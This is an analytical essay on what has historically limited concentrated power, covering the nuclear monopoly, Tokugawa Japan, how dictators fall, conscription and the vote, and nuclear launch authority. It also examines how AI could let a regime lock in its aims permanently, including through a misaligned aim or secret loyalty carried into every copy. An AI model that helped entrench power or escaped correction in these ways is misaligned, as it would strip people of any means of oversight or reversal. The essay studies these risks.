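Some American officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union could. Gentile finds that preventive war never became official policy but had high-level support. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the country prepare to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage, and revise its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these recommendations so that Truman would consider them carefully. They told him the decision was political and his to make, but did not argue against the change.

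Truman did not adopt preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman was looking back with ideas about deterrence that became common only after 1950, and that planners in the 1940s mostly thought about how to win a war. Still, the belief that America should never strike first made leaders cautious about proposing such an attack in public. Two officials did propose it publicly, but too late to exploit the monopoly. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the chief of the Air Force removed him from his post.

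A dictator in Truman's place might have had fewer scruples about using the atomic bomb, but would have had the same 22 bombers to deliver it. We therefore can't conclude that restraint alone prevented American domination. The shortage of bombs would also have weakened the ultimatum that Bertrand Russell favoured.

The monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming large. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960, and the 1960 arsenal had nearly 5,000 times the explosive power of the 1949 one. If the Soviet Union had needed 15 years to build a bomb instead of four, an American president might have had a decisive share of force. Spying helped shorten the gap. A history from Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, calls the information passed by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, a key factor in Soviet progress.

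A lead in AI could be much shorter than four years and give the same advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a five-month lead would represent as much progress as the gap between the first American and Soviet tests. But the leader would have only five months to turn new designs into weapons and decide what to do with them. The paper predicts that human decisions and slow experiments will speed up much less than research that computers can do alone. In the 1940s, bombers, assembly teams and intelligence all lagged behind the physics. If factories and armies lagged behind AI research in the same way, rivals might catch up before the leader could use its advantage. However, the paper also predicts that very fast industrial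 growth will follow, which would shorten the lag.

### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns kept control for so long partly because foreign powers left them alone. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord completing Japan's unification, ordered his officials in 1588 to collect swords, spears, bows and guns from farmers. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and in 1603 became shogun, the military ruler under a largely ceremonial emperor. He and his successors preserved the division between armed samurai and commoners, though many villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals.

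The roughly 260 lords were a greater danger than the farmers, since they had their own lands and soldiers. The shoguns never had a monopoly of weapons and relied on making it hard for the lords to join forces. From 1615 a lord could generally have only one castle, and needed permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage with another lord's family. From the 1630s lords had to live part of the time, typically every other year, in the shogun's capital at Edo (now Tokyo), and leave their wives and heirs there when they went home. The families were in effect hostages, and the journeys and second households used up money that might have paid for an army. Shoguns could also move a lord to a different domain or confiscate his land.

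The regime also prepared for disputed successions. Ieyasu set up branch families that could supply an heir if the main line died out, as it did in 1716. Senior councillors could govern when the shogun was a child or incompetent, so the system did not need a capable ruler in every generation.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's officials knew their coastal defences could not stop the ships, and they signed treaties that many samurai found humiliating. Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful domains whose lords' ancestors had been on the losing side in 1600, bought Western weapons. Chōshū also recruited commoners to fight beside its samurai, and in 1866 it repelled an army the shogun had sent to punish it. The last shogun resigned in November 1867, and his supporters lost the civil war that followed.

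It is hard to know how much of the long peace came from disarming farmers and supervising lords, because Japan had just had more than a century of civil war and many people gained from peace. The regime's end is more informative. Foreign pressure made the shogun look weak, foreign merchants sold weapons to his opponents, and lords who had obeyed for generations stopped doing so. Isolation had kept foreign rivals out while Japan fell further behind them. A ruler of the whole world could fall just as far behind what was technically possible, but there would be no outside rival to exploit the weakness.

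### How dictators lose office

Modern dictators have lost power to regime insiders far more often than to foreign intervention. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik collected data on every authoritarian leader who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

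The figures leave out leaders who died naturally in office or left through a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. They also describe the fall of leaders, which a regime can survive. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Counts also vary with the definition used. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a list with only about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015, though coups account for more than half of those too.

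Svolik attributes the pattern to the lack of an independent authority that could make a dictator keep his promises to his allies. Their only real protection is the threat to replace him. If he takes a little more power and they hesitate because they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed, he can try again from a stronger position. A few dictators become so strong that their allies can no longer threaten them. Svolik calls them established autocrats and finds that they usually lose power in some way other than a rebellion by their allies. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

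Obedient machines could give many more rulers this kind of security, but an invented example shows how much danger would remain. Suppose a dictator has a 6 percent chance each year of losing power in one of the ways Svolik counted, with the causes in the proportions he found. The table ignores natural death and assumes that removing one cause does not affect the others.

| Causes still possible | Yearly chance of losing power | Chance of lasting 50 years |
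|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 5% |
| All except removal by insiders | 1.9% | 38% |
| Only assassination and foreign intervention | 0.7% | 70% |
| Only assassination | 0.4% | 82% |

Stopping insiders makes the biggest difference, but most dictators would still fall within 50 years. The causes of their fall also overlap. Svolik classes Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu as removed by an uprising in 1989, but the protests succeeded after the army refused to keep using force against the population. A machine army would have removed that kind of uprising as a cause too. But insiders who could no longer stage a coup might instead help an assassin or a foreign power.

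### How AI could preserve an institution's aims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to lock in almost any set of values. People could preserve a detailed statement of those values without error and build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim is about feasibility, not whether anyone would do this. Lock-in would also require AI systems that reliably adopt the aims their designers intend, and an institution strong enough at the start to defend itself.

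Preserving information is the easiest part, because computers can compare copies and repair the ones that differ. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next check. With a majority vote, the chance of keeping the wrong digit is about 0.03 percent with three copies and less than one in two billion with 11. Each check restores the damaged copies, so errors don't accumulate as they do when scribes copy a manuscript.

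A perfectly preserved text can still be hard to apply. Judges disagree, for example, about what the US Constitution means for technologies its framers never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could also preserve a mind, by storing the original AI system and restarting an unaltered copy whenever a difficult question arose. A more speculative version would use a computer emulation of a founder's brain. The restarted copy could learn about the new situation and judge it by the original values, without having lived through the centuries in between.

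The institution would then need workers and guards who followed those judgements. AI systems copied from one tested original would not age or need to train successors who might think differently, and they could check one another's work. Human institutions have never had such workers. A monastery or a political party has to recruit new members in every generation, with no guarantee that they will believe what the founders believed.

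### Which causes of collapse would remain

A ruler's death would matter much less if an AI-run institution could keep pursuing the ruler's aims. Advances in medicine might also let a ruler live far longer.

AI could remove most of the violence from a disputed succession, since rival heirs could not fight if every weapon obeyed the heir named by the rules of succession. But someone has to write those rules, and they may not cover every case. If a ruler named a new heir the night before dying and the old heir called the document a forgery, the AI would have to determine which claim was valid. The outcome would then depend on what evidence the AI accepted, and an insider who could falsify that evidence might take power without fighting.

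Defection by allies caused most of the exits from power that Svolik counted. It would become much rarer once machines had replaced the generals, the ministers and eventually the engineers. The remaining danger to the ruler would come from the machines, and would depend on whether they had the aims their designers intended.

A revolt would also be much harder to win without soldiers or officials who might change sides, and surveillance could expose the organisers before they gathered a crowd.

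AI does not remove the threat from foreign rivals, because they can have AI too. Svolik's count of 16 leaders removed by foreign intervention probably understates this threat. His data begin after the Second World War, when conquest was unusually rare, and a lost war can also lead insiders to remove a leader. A regime could escape the threat by dominating the world, or by becoming so well defended that nobody would gain from attacking it. Finnveden and colleagues also consider an agreement in which most of the world's economic and military powers set up a lasting institution together. Such an agreement could entrench good rules as well as bad ones.

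Some regimes have ended without an armed defeat because their leaders' values drifted. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, rose through the Communist Party and then introduced reforms that helped to end its rule. Restarting unaltered copies of an AI system would guard against such drift better than any school or party has, but only if the copies controlled the institution. If a living ruler could overrule them, the ruler's own values could still drift.

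Non-political disasters, such as a pandemic, a huge volcanic eruption or an accident with a new technology, could also destroy the institution, along with much else. AI might help to prevent them, but a single world regime would have no outsiders to learn from, and none who could rebuild after a disaster.

### How small risks add up

A regime can last a long time without being invulnerable, but to last for millennia it needs a very low risk of overthrow each year. If that yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

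| Yearly chance of overthrow | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime that faces the same risk of falling every year, however small, is certain to fall eventually. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the regime has an even chance of falling within about 69 years. It would need a yearly risk below one in a million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

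The risk that the regime falls may not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 50 years as the regime improves its machines and eliminates its opponents. The regime would then have about a 48 percent chance of never falling. Finnveden and colleagues' most extreme claims therefore depend on risks that keep shrinking or that start extremely low. A regime with a risk of 0.1 percent a year would still be terrible for the people under it, since it would have about a 90 percent chance of outlasting everyone alive at its founding.

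Uncertainty about the risk also makes very long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose a regime's yearly risk of falling is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. At the average risk, about 0.5 percent, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But at 0.01 percent it would have a 90 percent chance, so its overall chance is about 45 percent. Evidence that most regimes would probably fall quickly therefore doesn't show that a very long-lived one is improbable.

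### Rivals, second thoughts and errors

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, and a sceptic can expect rivals to catch up with a leader in AI too. Someone who fears a permanent monopoly can reply that the United States never attacked the Soviet bomb programme, and that a more ruthless leader might forbid every other country to build advanced AI and use machines to enforce the ban. That leader would have to act early, while its advantage was still uncertain and its rivals might have nuclear weapons. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a technological lead doesn't become permanent rule by itself, but much weaker evidence about a regime that already controls the world, because such a regime could stop a rival before it started.

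Rulers may also change their minds, or never want to bind themselves. A dictator who can still rewrite the machines' instructions has not locked in any particular values. To lock them in, he would have to give up that power and obey his own past decisions, which many rulers would presumably refuse to do. But a ruler who distrusted his heirs might keep the power for life and arrange for the instructions to become fixed at his death. Even if he did not, a successor could fix them. If each new ruler had a 10 percent chance of making the system irreversible, the chance that at least one of 20 successive rulers would do so would be 88 percent, and after that nobody could reverse course.

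The possibility of error is a more serious difficulty for claims about millions of years. Majority votes among copies can't correct a flaw that was in the original. Eleven perfect copies would preserve a bad description of the founders' values, or a secret loyalty or misaligned aim that nobody noticed before copying. Finnveden and colleagues' error correction is therefore much more convincing for stored data than for an AI system's judgement in situations its designers never tested. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century could shape the very long-term future, acknowledged that little work supported this part of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

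However, an error in the machines would not necessarily free anyone. It could make them stop working, but it could also make them pursue some other aim just as persistently, or destroy the society they were guarding. Designers could reduce the danger by using several different AI systems to check each other, but they would then have to settle what happens when the systems disagree. Nobody knows how low the yearly risk could go, because no electronic computer has run for even a century.

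## Do citizens keep political power when armies do not need them?

Citizens could also lose power without a coup or a dictator. A government might keep holding elections but respond less and less to voters, because it no longer needed them as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. This worry draws on an old theory that the people a state needs to fight its wars gain a share in governing it.

### Horses, rifles and atomic bombs

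In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle matched kinds of armed force to kinds of government. Cavalry favoured rule by a few, because only the rich could keep horses. Heavy infantry favoured a somewhat wider ruling class, because its soldiers needed enough money for armour. Light infantry and navies favoured democracy, because a poor man could throw a javelin or pull an oar. He noticed that light troops often beat the rich in civil conflicts, and he advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light infantry.

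George Orwell made a similar argument about the cost of weapons in "You and the Atom Bomb", an essay of October 1945. He thought that expensive weapons favour despotism, while a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" until someone finds a way to counter it. He classed tanks and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and longbows and rifles as democratic ones. Orwell feared that the atomic bomb would leave two or three huge states in permanent control of everyone else.

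Algerian rebels with rifles and home-made bombs won independence from France in 1962, two years after France had tested a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but they can't search houses or patrol streets, so we can infer little from their price about who will control a city.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in war. He argued that a society that needs a high ratio becomes less unequal, because its rulers have to win the cooperation of ordinary people. This was mainly a claim about wealth and privilege. Andreski treated the obedience a state could impose on its people as a separate matter, so a society with an army of millions could be fairly equal without being at all free.

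### Why armies grew and shrank

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines what made mass armies possible. It uses data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 cases that each cover one country in one year of war. The average army grew from about 95,000 soldiers in the 17th century to 2.8 million in the 20th, but the share of the population under arms stayed just below 2 percent for three centuries before rising to 3.4 percent.

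"Technology and the Era of the Mass Army" attributes the rise of mass armies to the railway, which could supply forces far too large to live off the land. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war. It fell by about the same amount after 1970, when cruise missiles became practical and armies could destroy distant targets without sending many soldiers. Many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army, but it made no clear difference to the share under arms across the great powers.

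These findings are correlations, and the one about railways is more convincing. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments facing war usually took control of railways without building more, which makes it less likely that countries built railways because they wanted large armies. They cite no similar evidence about missiles, and the great powers fought few wars after 1970, which could also explain why armies shrank. If Onorato and colleagues are right about both technologies, citizens' value as soldiers was falling well before anyone thought of replacing them with AI.

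### Why an elite might give soldiers the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how mass armies could lead to democracy. In the model, a rich elite needs poor citizens to fight hard and can promise them money in return, but the elite will be tempted to stop paying once peace seems secure.

A simplified version shows when the promise is believable. Suppose the elite pays citizens a share *t* of its income every year. If it stops, they won't fight in the next war, and the defeat costs the elite a share *L* of its income for ever. Let *q* be the yearly chance of war, and let β be the value of next year's income compared with this year's. The elite will keep paying only if

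*t* ≤ *L* × β²*q* / [1 − β(1 − *q*)].

If β is 0.95 and *L* is 0.4, the elite will pay up to 25 percent of its income when the chance of war is 10 percent a year, but no more than 6 percent when the chance is 1 percent. Soldiers who want 15 percent can therefore trust the elite's promise just after a war, when another seems likely, but not in a long peace. If the elite gives them the vote while war still seems likely, they can set the taxes themselves and no longer have to trust the promise.

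When fighting is burdensome enough for the soldiers, the outcome in Ticchi and Vindigni's full model depends on how much the elite stands to lose.

| Elite's loss from a defeat | What the elite concedes | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Nothing | Much of Latin America and Africa in the 20th century |
| Intermediate | The vote | Britain and the United States |
| Very large | Money, but not power | Prussia and the German Empire |

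Germany's rulers introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889 but kept real power. Britain's Parliament expanded the electorate from 8 million to 21 million near the end of the First World War. Ticchi and Vindigni chose these cases to fit the model, so they illustrate it but don't test it. Britain also widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without fighting a war on that scale. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute those earlier reforms to other causes, including fear of revolution.

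With an army of obedient robots, the elite could stop paying the citizens and still win the war. *L* in the formula would then be zero, and so would the largest payment citizens could expect. In the model, such an elite therefore has no military reason to make new concessions. The model is much less informative about whether citizens would lose a vote they already had, because it treats the transfer of power as permanent.

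### Conscription and the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the connection directly in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018). They examined 1,371 cases, each covering one country in one year when some men still could not vote, and found 47 extensions of the vote to more men. They then estimated how likely an extension was in each set of circumstances.

| | Yearly chance in peacetime | Yearly chance in wartime |
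|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Over four years, the chance of extending the vote would be about 40 percent for a country fighting with conscripts and 9 percent for a country with conscripts at peace. This supports the idea of a bargain, since conscripts were more likely to gain the vote during war, when they were most likely to die. In 1917, for example, Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and those under 21.

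As a placebo test, Ingesson and colleagues also checked whether conscription appeared to help women get the vote, and it did not. Hardly any country conscripted women, so such a link might have meant that some general effect of war explained the result. The result also held when they compared each country only with itself at other times. This is better evidence of cause than a plain correlation, but governments still chose when to conscript and fight, and 47 extensions is a small number.

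The paper's other results count against the broader theory. Conscription was not clearly connected with whether a country became or remained a democracy, and it did not protect elected governments from coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the 20th century, and its armed forces still seized power in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

### Conscripting the rich

The best evidence that mass armies gave ordinary people influence comes from taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that stayed out. Hemel reports in *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book, that the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the war, and from 10 to 17 percent in the others. If the rate in the mobilised countries would otherwise have risen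 by the same seven points, the war added about 52 points.

That "if" is the weak point of the method, since countries did not join the war at random. But the comparison does rule out anything that affected both groups equally, and the gap between them is very large. Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, a study of inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, used the same kind of comparison and found very strong evidence for an effect of mass mobilisation and little for an effect of extending the vote. This is evidence against relying on elections alone to protect ordinary people's interests.

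Other researchers have found limits to the effect. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited*, a study of 20 developed economies, finds that taxes on the rich rose much less where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments wanted the rich to rebuild it. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that mass war raises these taxes only when the elite lacks the resources to prevent the increase.

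Scheve and Stasavage think mobilisation raised taxes on the rich by changing people's ideas of fairness. If the state conscripted young men, it seemed fair to conscript wealth too. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more, because the army needed young men from poor families and the rich could not supply enough themselves. If AI removed the need for soldiers, the poor would lose this bargaining power, but a new argument about fairness could still persuade voters. Neither explanation accounts very well for why the top American income tax rate stayed above 90 percent for a decade after the Korean War. Habits and institutions created by a war can evidently outlast it for some time.

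In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said he expected drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars and did not expect the high tax rates to return.

### A state that lives on machines

Ending conscription removes only one of the reasons a government has to care about its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that AI could remove most of them. People influence a state openly by voting and protesting, but also because it needs them as workers, officials and soldiers. If machines did all this work, people would be left with only votes and protests, which might give them less influence than they appear to.

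As in Torges's account of armies, nobody would have to plan this, because each step could make sense on its own. The losses would also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed workers could use some of their profits to lobby for rules that suited them. Elections might continue while government became too fast and complicated for voters to follow.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a state where machines do most of the work to one that lives on oil. A government that depends on income tax has a selfish reason to educate its people and keep them healthy. Suppose it spends $1,000 a year on a citizen and this raises his output by $5,000. At a 30 percent tax rate, the government gets $1,500 back. If machines do most of the work and the same spending raises his output by only $500, it gets back $150. Any further spending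 then depends on goodwill or political pressure. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about a future in which AI companies provide most of a government's revenue, and adds that healthy and happy people are less likely to rebel. A government with a robot army would worry less about rebellion.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. This is a correlation, and many of the oil exporters were autocracies before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil business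 from foreign companies and started to receive most of the money.

If Ross and Andersen are right, much depends on who collects the profits from AI. Existing institutions matter too. Norway was a secure democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one. Several Gulf monarchies, by contrast, give their citizens generous benefits but almost no say in government. Many people might accept that arrangement, but they would have little protection if a later ruler spent the money on something else.

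Oil states are also an incomplete comparison, because even the richest still need people to run them. Several Gulf states hire most of their workers from abroad, and some also recruit foreign soldiers, but hired foreigners can still quit, go home or change sides. Early modern European states also hired foreign soldiers. By one estimate that Onorato and colleagues cite, foreigners made up over four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War.

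### Conscript dictatorships and volunteer democracies

Mass armies did not always bring political freedom in the 20th century. The Soviet Union had more than ten million people under arms by the end of the Second World War, and Stalin gave up none of his power. Nazi Germany and Mao's China also conscripted on a huge scale. A dictator who needs millions of soldiers can use patriotism, fear or the threat of a worse enemy to get them. The need for soldiers gives citizens something to bargain with, but they also have to be able to organise and refuse to serve.

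Democracies have survived the end of conscription. Britain ended it in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone as a result. The United States had lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 only in 1971, after protesters against the Vietnam War argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, but 18-to-20-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without expecting them to fight.

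This is good evidence that citizens can keep political rights for at least half a century after the army stops needing most of them. It doesn't test the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because these governments still depended on their citizens for taxes and labour, and the professional soldiers were citizens too. No modern state has yet been able to do without its people for taxes, labour and soldiers all at once, so neither side has a case that settles the question.

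Citizens would also still have the vote while automation was under way, and could use it to claim a share of the profits or to keep humans in important posts. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could even strengthen democracy by making it easier to find out what large numbers of people want. It is hard to say whether voters would see the danger early enough, since each step of automation might make them richer.

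### Cheap drones

Drones could spread force more widely instead of concentrating it. Relative to the damage it can do, a small attack drone costs less than many rifles did a few years ago, and people can build one from hobbyist parts, so it looks like a democratic weapon by Orwell's test. In Myanmar, groups resisting the military government that seized power in 2021 had no air force but used such drones to bomb army outposts.

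But Orwell added the condition that nobody has found a way to counter the weapon. Myanmar's army bought jammers and large numbers of drones, and by 2025 the resistance had lost much of its early advantage. Most of the cheap drone parts come from China, so a foreign government can strongly influence which side gets them.

Cheap weapons may also favour the richer side once they no longer need human operators. Suppose a rebellion has 100,000 supporters and $50 million, the government has 10,000 loyal soldiers and $5 billion, and each weapon costs $500. If every weapon needs its own operator, the rebels can field 100,000 weapons and the government only 10,000. If weapons need no operators, the rebels can still field 100,000, but the government can field 10 million.

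| | Weapons the rebels can use | Weapons the government can use |
|---|---|---|
| Each weapon needs one person | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Weapons need no operators | 100,000 | 10 million |

The rebels go from outnumbering the government ten to one to being outnumbered a hundred to one, though the price of a weapon has not changed. The rifle favoured ordinary people partly because it was cheap and partly because each one needed somebody to fire it. Most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots in 2025, so they were closer to the first row. Better software would move drones towards the second row, giving the government the advantage unless the rebels could capture its drones, jam them or destroy the factories that made them.

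## What has restrained those who command nuclear weapons?

The president of the United States can order the launch of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, and a few officers can carry out the order. Nuclear command is therefore the closest modern case to one person controlling overwhelming force. No president has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, but it is hard to tell how much of that restraint came from the people below the president.

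Presidential control began as a way to restrain generals. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that Harry Truman had little to do with the timing of the attack on Hiroshima. Under a directive of July 1945, the air force was to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and more as they became ready. Truman intervened on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed. According to one cabinet member's diary, he said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to release a third bomb over Japan without the president's express authority.

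In 1948 Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb, and that September his National Security Council made the president's control formal policy. Today the usual argument for the president's control is that it ensures the country can use the weapons quickly, which is almost the opposite of Truman's argument.

### How a launch order reaches the crews

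An order could begin in two ways. Early-warning officers might wake the president to report an attack, or the president might contact the military unprompted. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take half that. Once the military has detected the attack and allowed time to transmit orders, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A president who started the process might face no deadline at all, but the steps would be much the same:

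1. A military aide who always stays near the president opens the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack plans. The president may consult advisers but does not have to.
2. The president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit", so that officers at the Pentagon's command centre know who is calling.
3. The officers send the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It gives the attack plan and launch time, along with codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons.
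4. The crews compare the message with codes from a locked safe and carry out the plan.

Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

Every safeguard in this sequence protects against somebody other than the president. The biscuit would expose an impostor, and the codes in the message would expose a forged order. In the 1940s anyone who had a bomb could detonate it, but since the 1960s the United States has fitted weapons with locks that a thief or a rogue crew can't open without codes from higher command. The rule that two people must act together stops any one officer from launching alone.

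The two-person rule is much weaker against a bad order from the top. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys for the crew to "vote" for a launch, and two votes are enough. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused, though this is true only if the six make up three whole crews. Four refusals from four different crews would stop the launch.

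The table assumes that each officer decides independently.

| Chance that each officer refuses | Chance that a given crew votes to launch | Chance that the missiles leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99% |
| 30% | 49% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |

The order would probably succeed even if almost a third of launch officers would refuse it. The threshold is low because an enemy attack might destroy several of the crews, but this also allows the squadron to fire even if most of its officers refuse.

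The armed forces also screen the people who handle nuclear weapons for reliability. The president, whom the voters choose, goes through no such screening.

### Genuine orders and lawful orders

Military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Lawyers check the prepared plans against these rules in advance. But a plan that would be lawful in response to a massive attack could be plainly unlawful in peacetime, and a crew in an underground bunker can't tell which situation it is in, because the launch message doesn't include the president's reasons for the order.

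The judgement therefore falls to a few senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information before refusing. John Hyten, who led it in 2017, said he would offer the president alternatives to an illegal strike (Insinna 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). The Congressional Research Service also thinks that doubts about legality would more often lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

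Questions and delays helped to defeat martial law in Seoul in 2024, and they might also help to stop a nuclear launch if no attack was under way, but they would help much less in a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president who launched for no reason, but that there was not much protection against one who behaved erratically during a war. The law also allows more in wartime. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if someone could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

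*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) observes that military doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but offers no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. *Who Checks the President?* (Rasmussen and Kwan, 2026) argues that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military, should check contentious policies. This is a sensible rule for most policies, because officers who choose which lawful orders to obey are also dangerous. But Congress could not meet in ten minutes, so a few officers might be the only people able to stop a nuclear order.

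### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He asked an instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that some check existed to stop one man from launching on a whim, according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*

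Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that the Air Force took Hering off the course and that he had to leave the service after two years of appeals. He had not refused to launch anything, but an Air Force board had decided that a launch officer did not need to know the answer to his question. The Air Force could reasonably fear that retaliation would be less certain if crews wanted evidence of the president's sanity, but it never explained how a crew could recognise an order from an insane president.

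Another launch officer, Blair, knew just as little that October, when US forces went on alert during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), he recalls taking the keys and codes from the safe and strapping himself into his chair to wait for the order to fire. Hundreds of hours in simulators had taught him to expect it. Nobody in the bunker knew that President Richard Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence" and that his subordinates had raised the alert without him. Although only Nixon could order a launch, other people could bring the forces much closer to one.

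### Schlesinger and the last days of Nixon

Nixon's subordinates had tried to slow him down before. In 1969 he ordered a secret nuclear alert, hoping to make the Soviet Union think he might be reckless enough to use nuclear weapons. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made excuses about exercises and readiness in the hope that Nixon would forget. The stalling failed because Nixon did not lose interest. One of the bombers in the alert came dangerously close to an accident, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose account appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016).

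By the summer of 1974 Nixon was close to impeachment and drinking heavily. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) quotes him telling reporters that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military leaders to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on a nuclear order from the president.

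It is uncertain whether Schlesinger did this. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* (2017) says that most historians believe he did, while History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* calls the story a myth. The historian Stanley Kutler, cited in Time, pointed out that no documents corroborate the story and no other official described the same events. Schlesinger said at the time that he had been careful not to interfere with the proper chain of command.

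Newspapers also reported in 1974 that Schlesinger feared Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly and order them to block the constitutional process. If the reports were right, he was worried about something close to a self-coup, which would depend much more on troops than on nuclear weapons.

### Petrov and the false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system misclassified as rocket engines.

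Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the Soviet leaders might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as genuine. His decision still kept a false report from people who would have had only minutes to examine it. He used knowledge that was not built into the warning system, such as what a sensible enemy would do.

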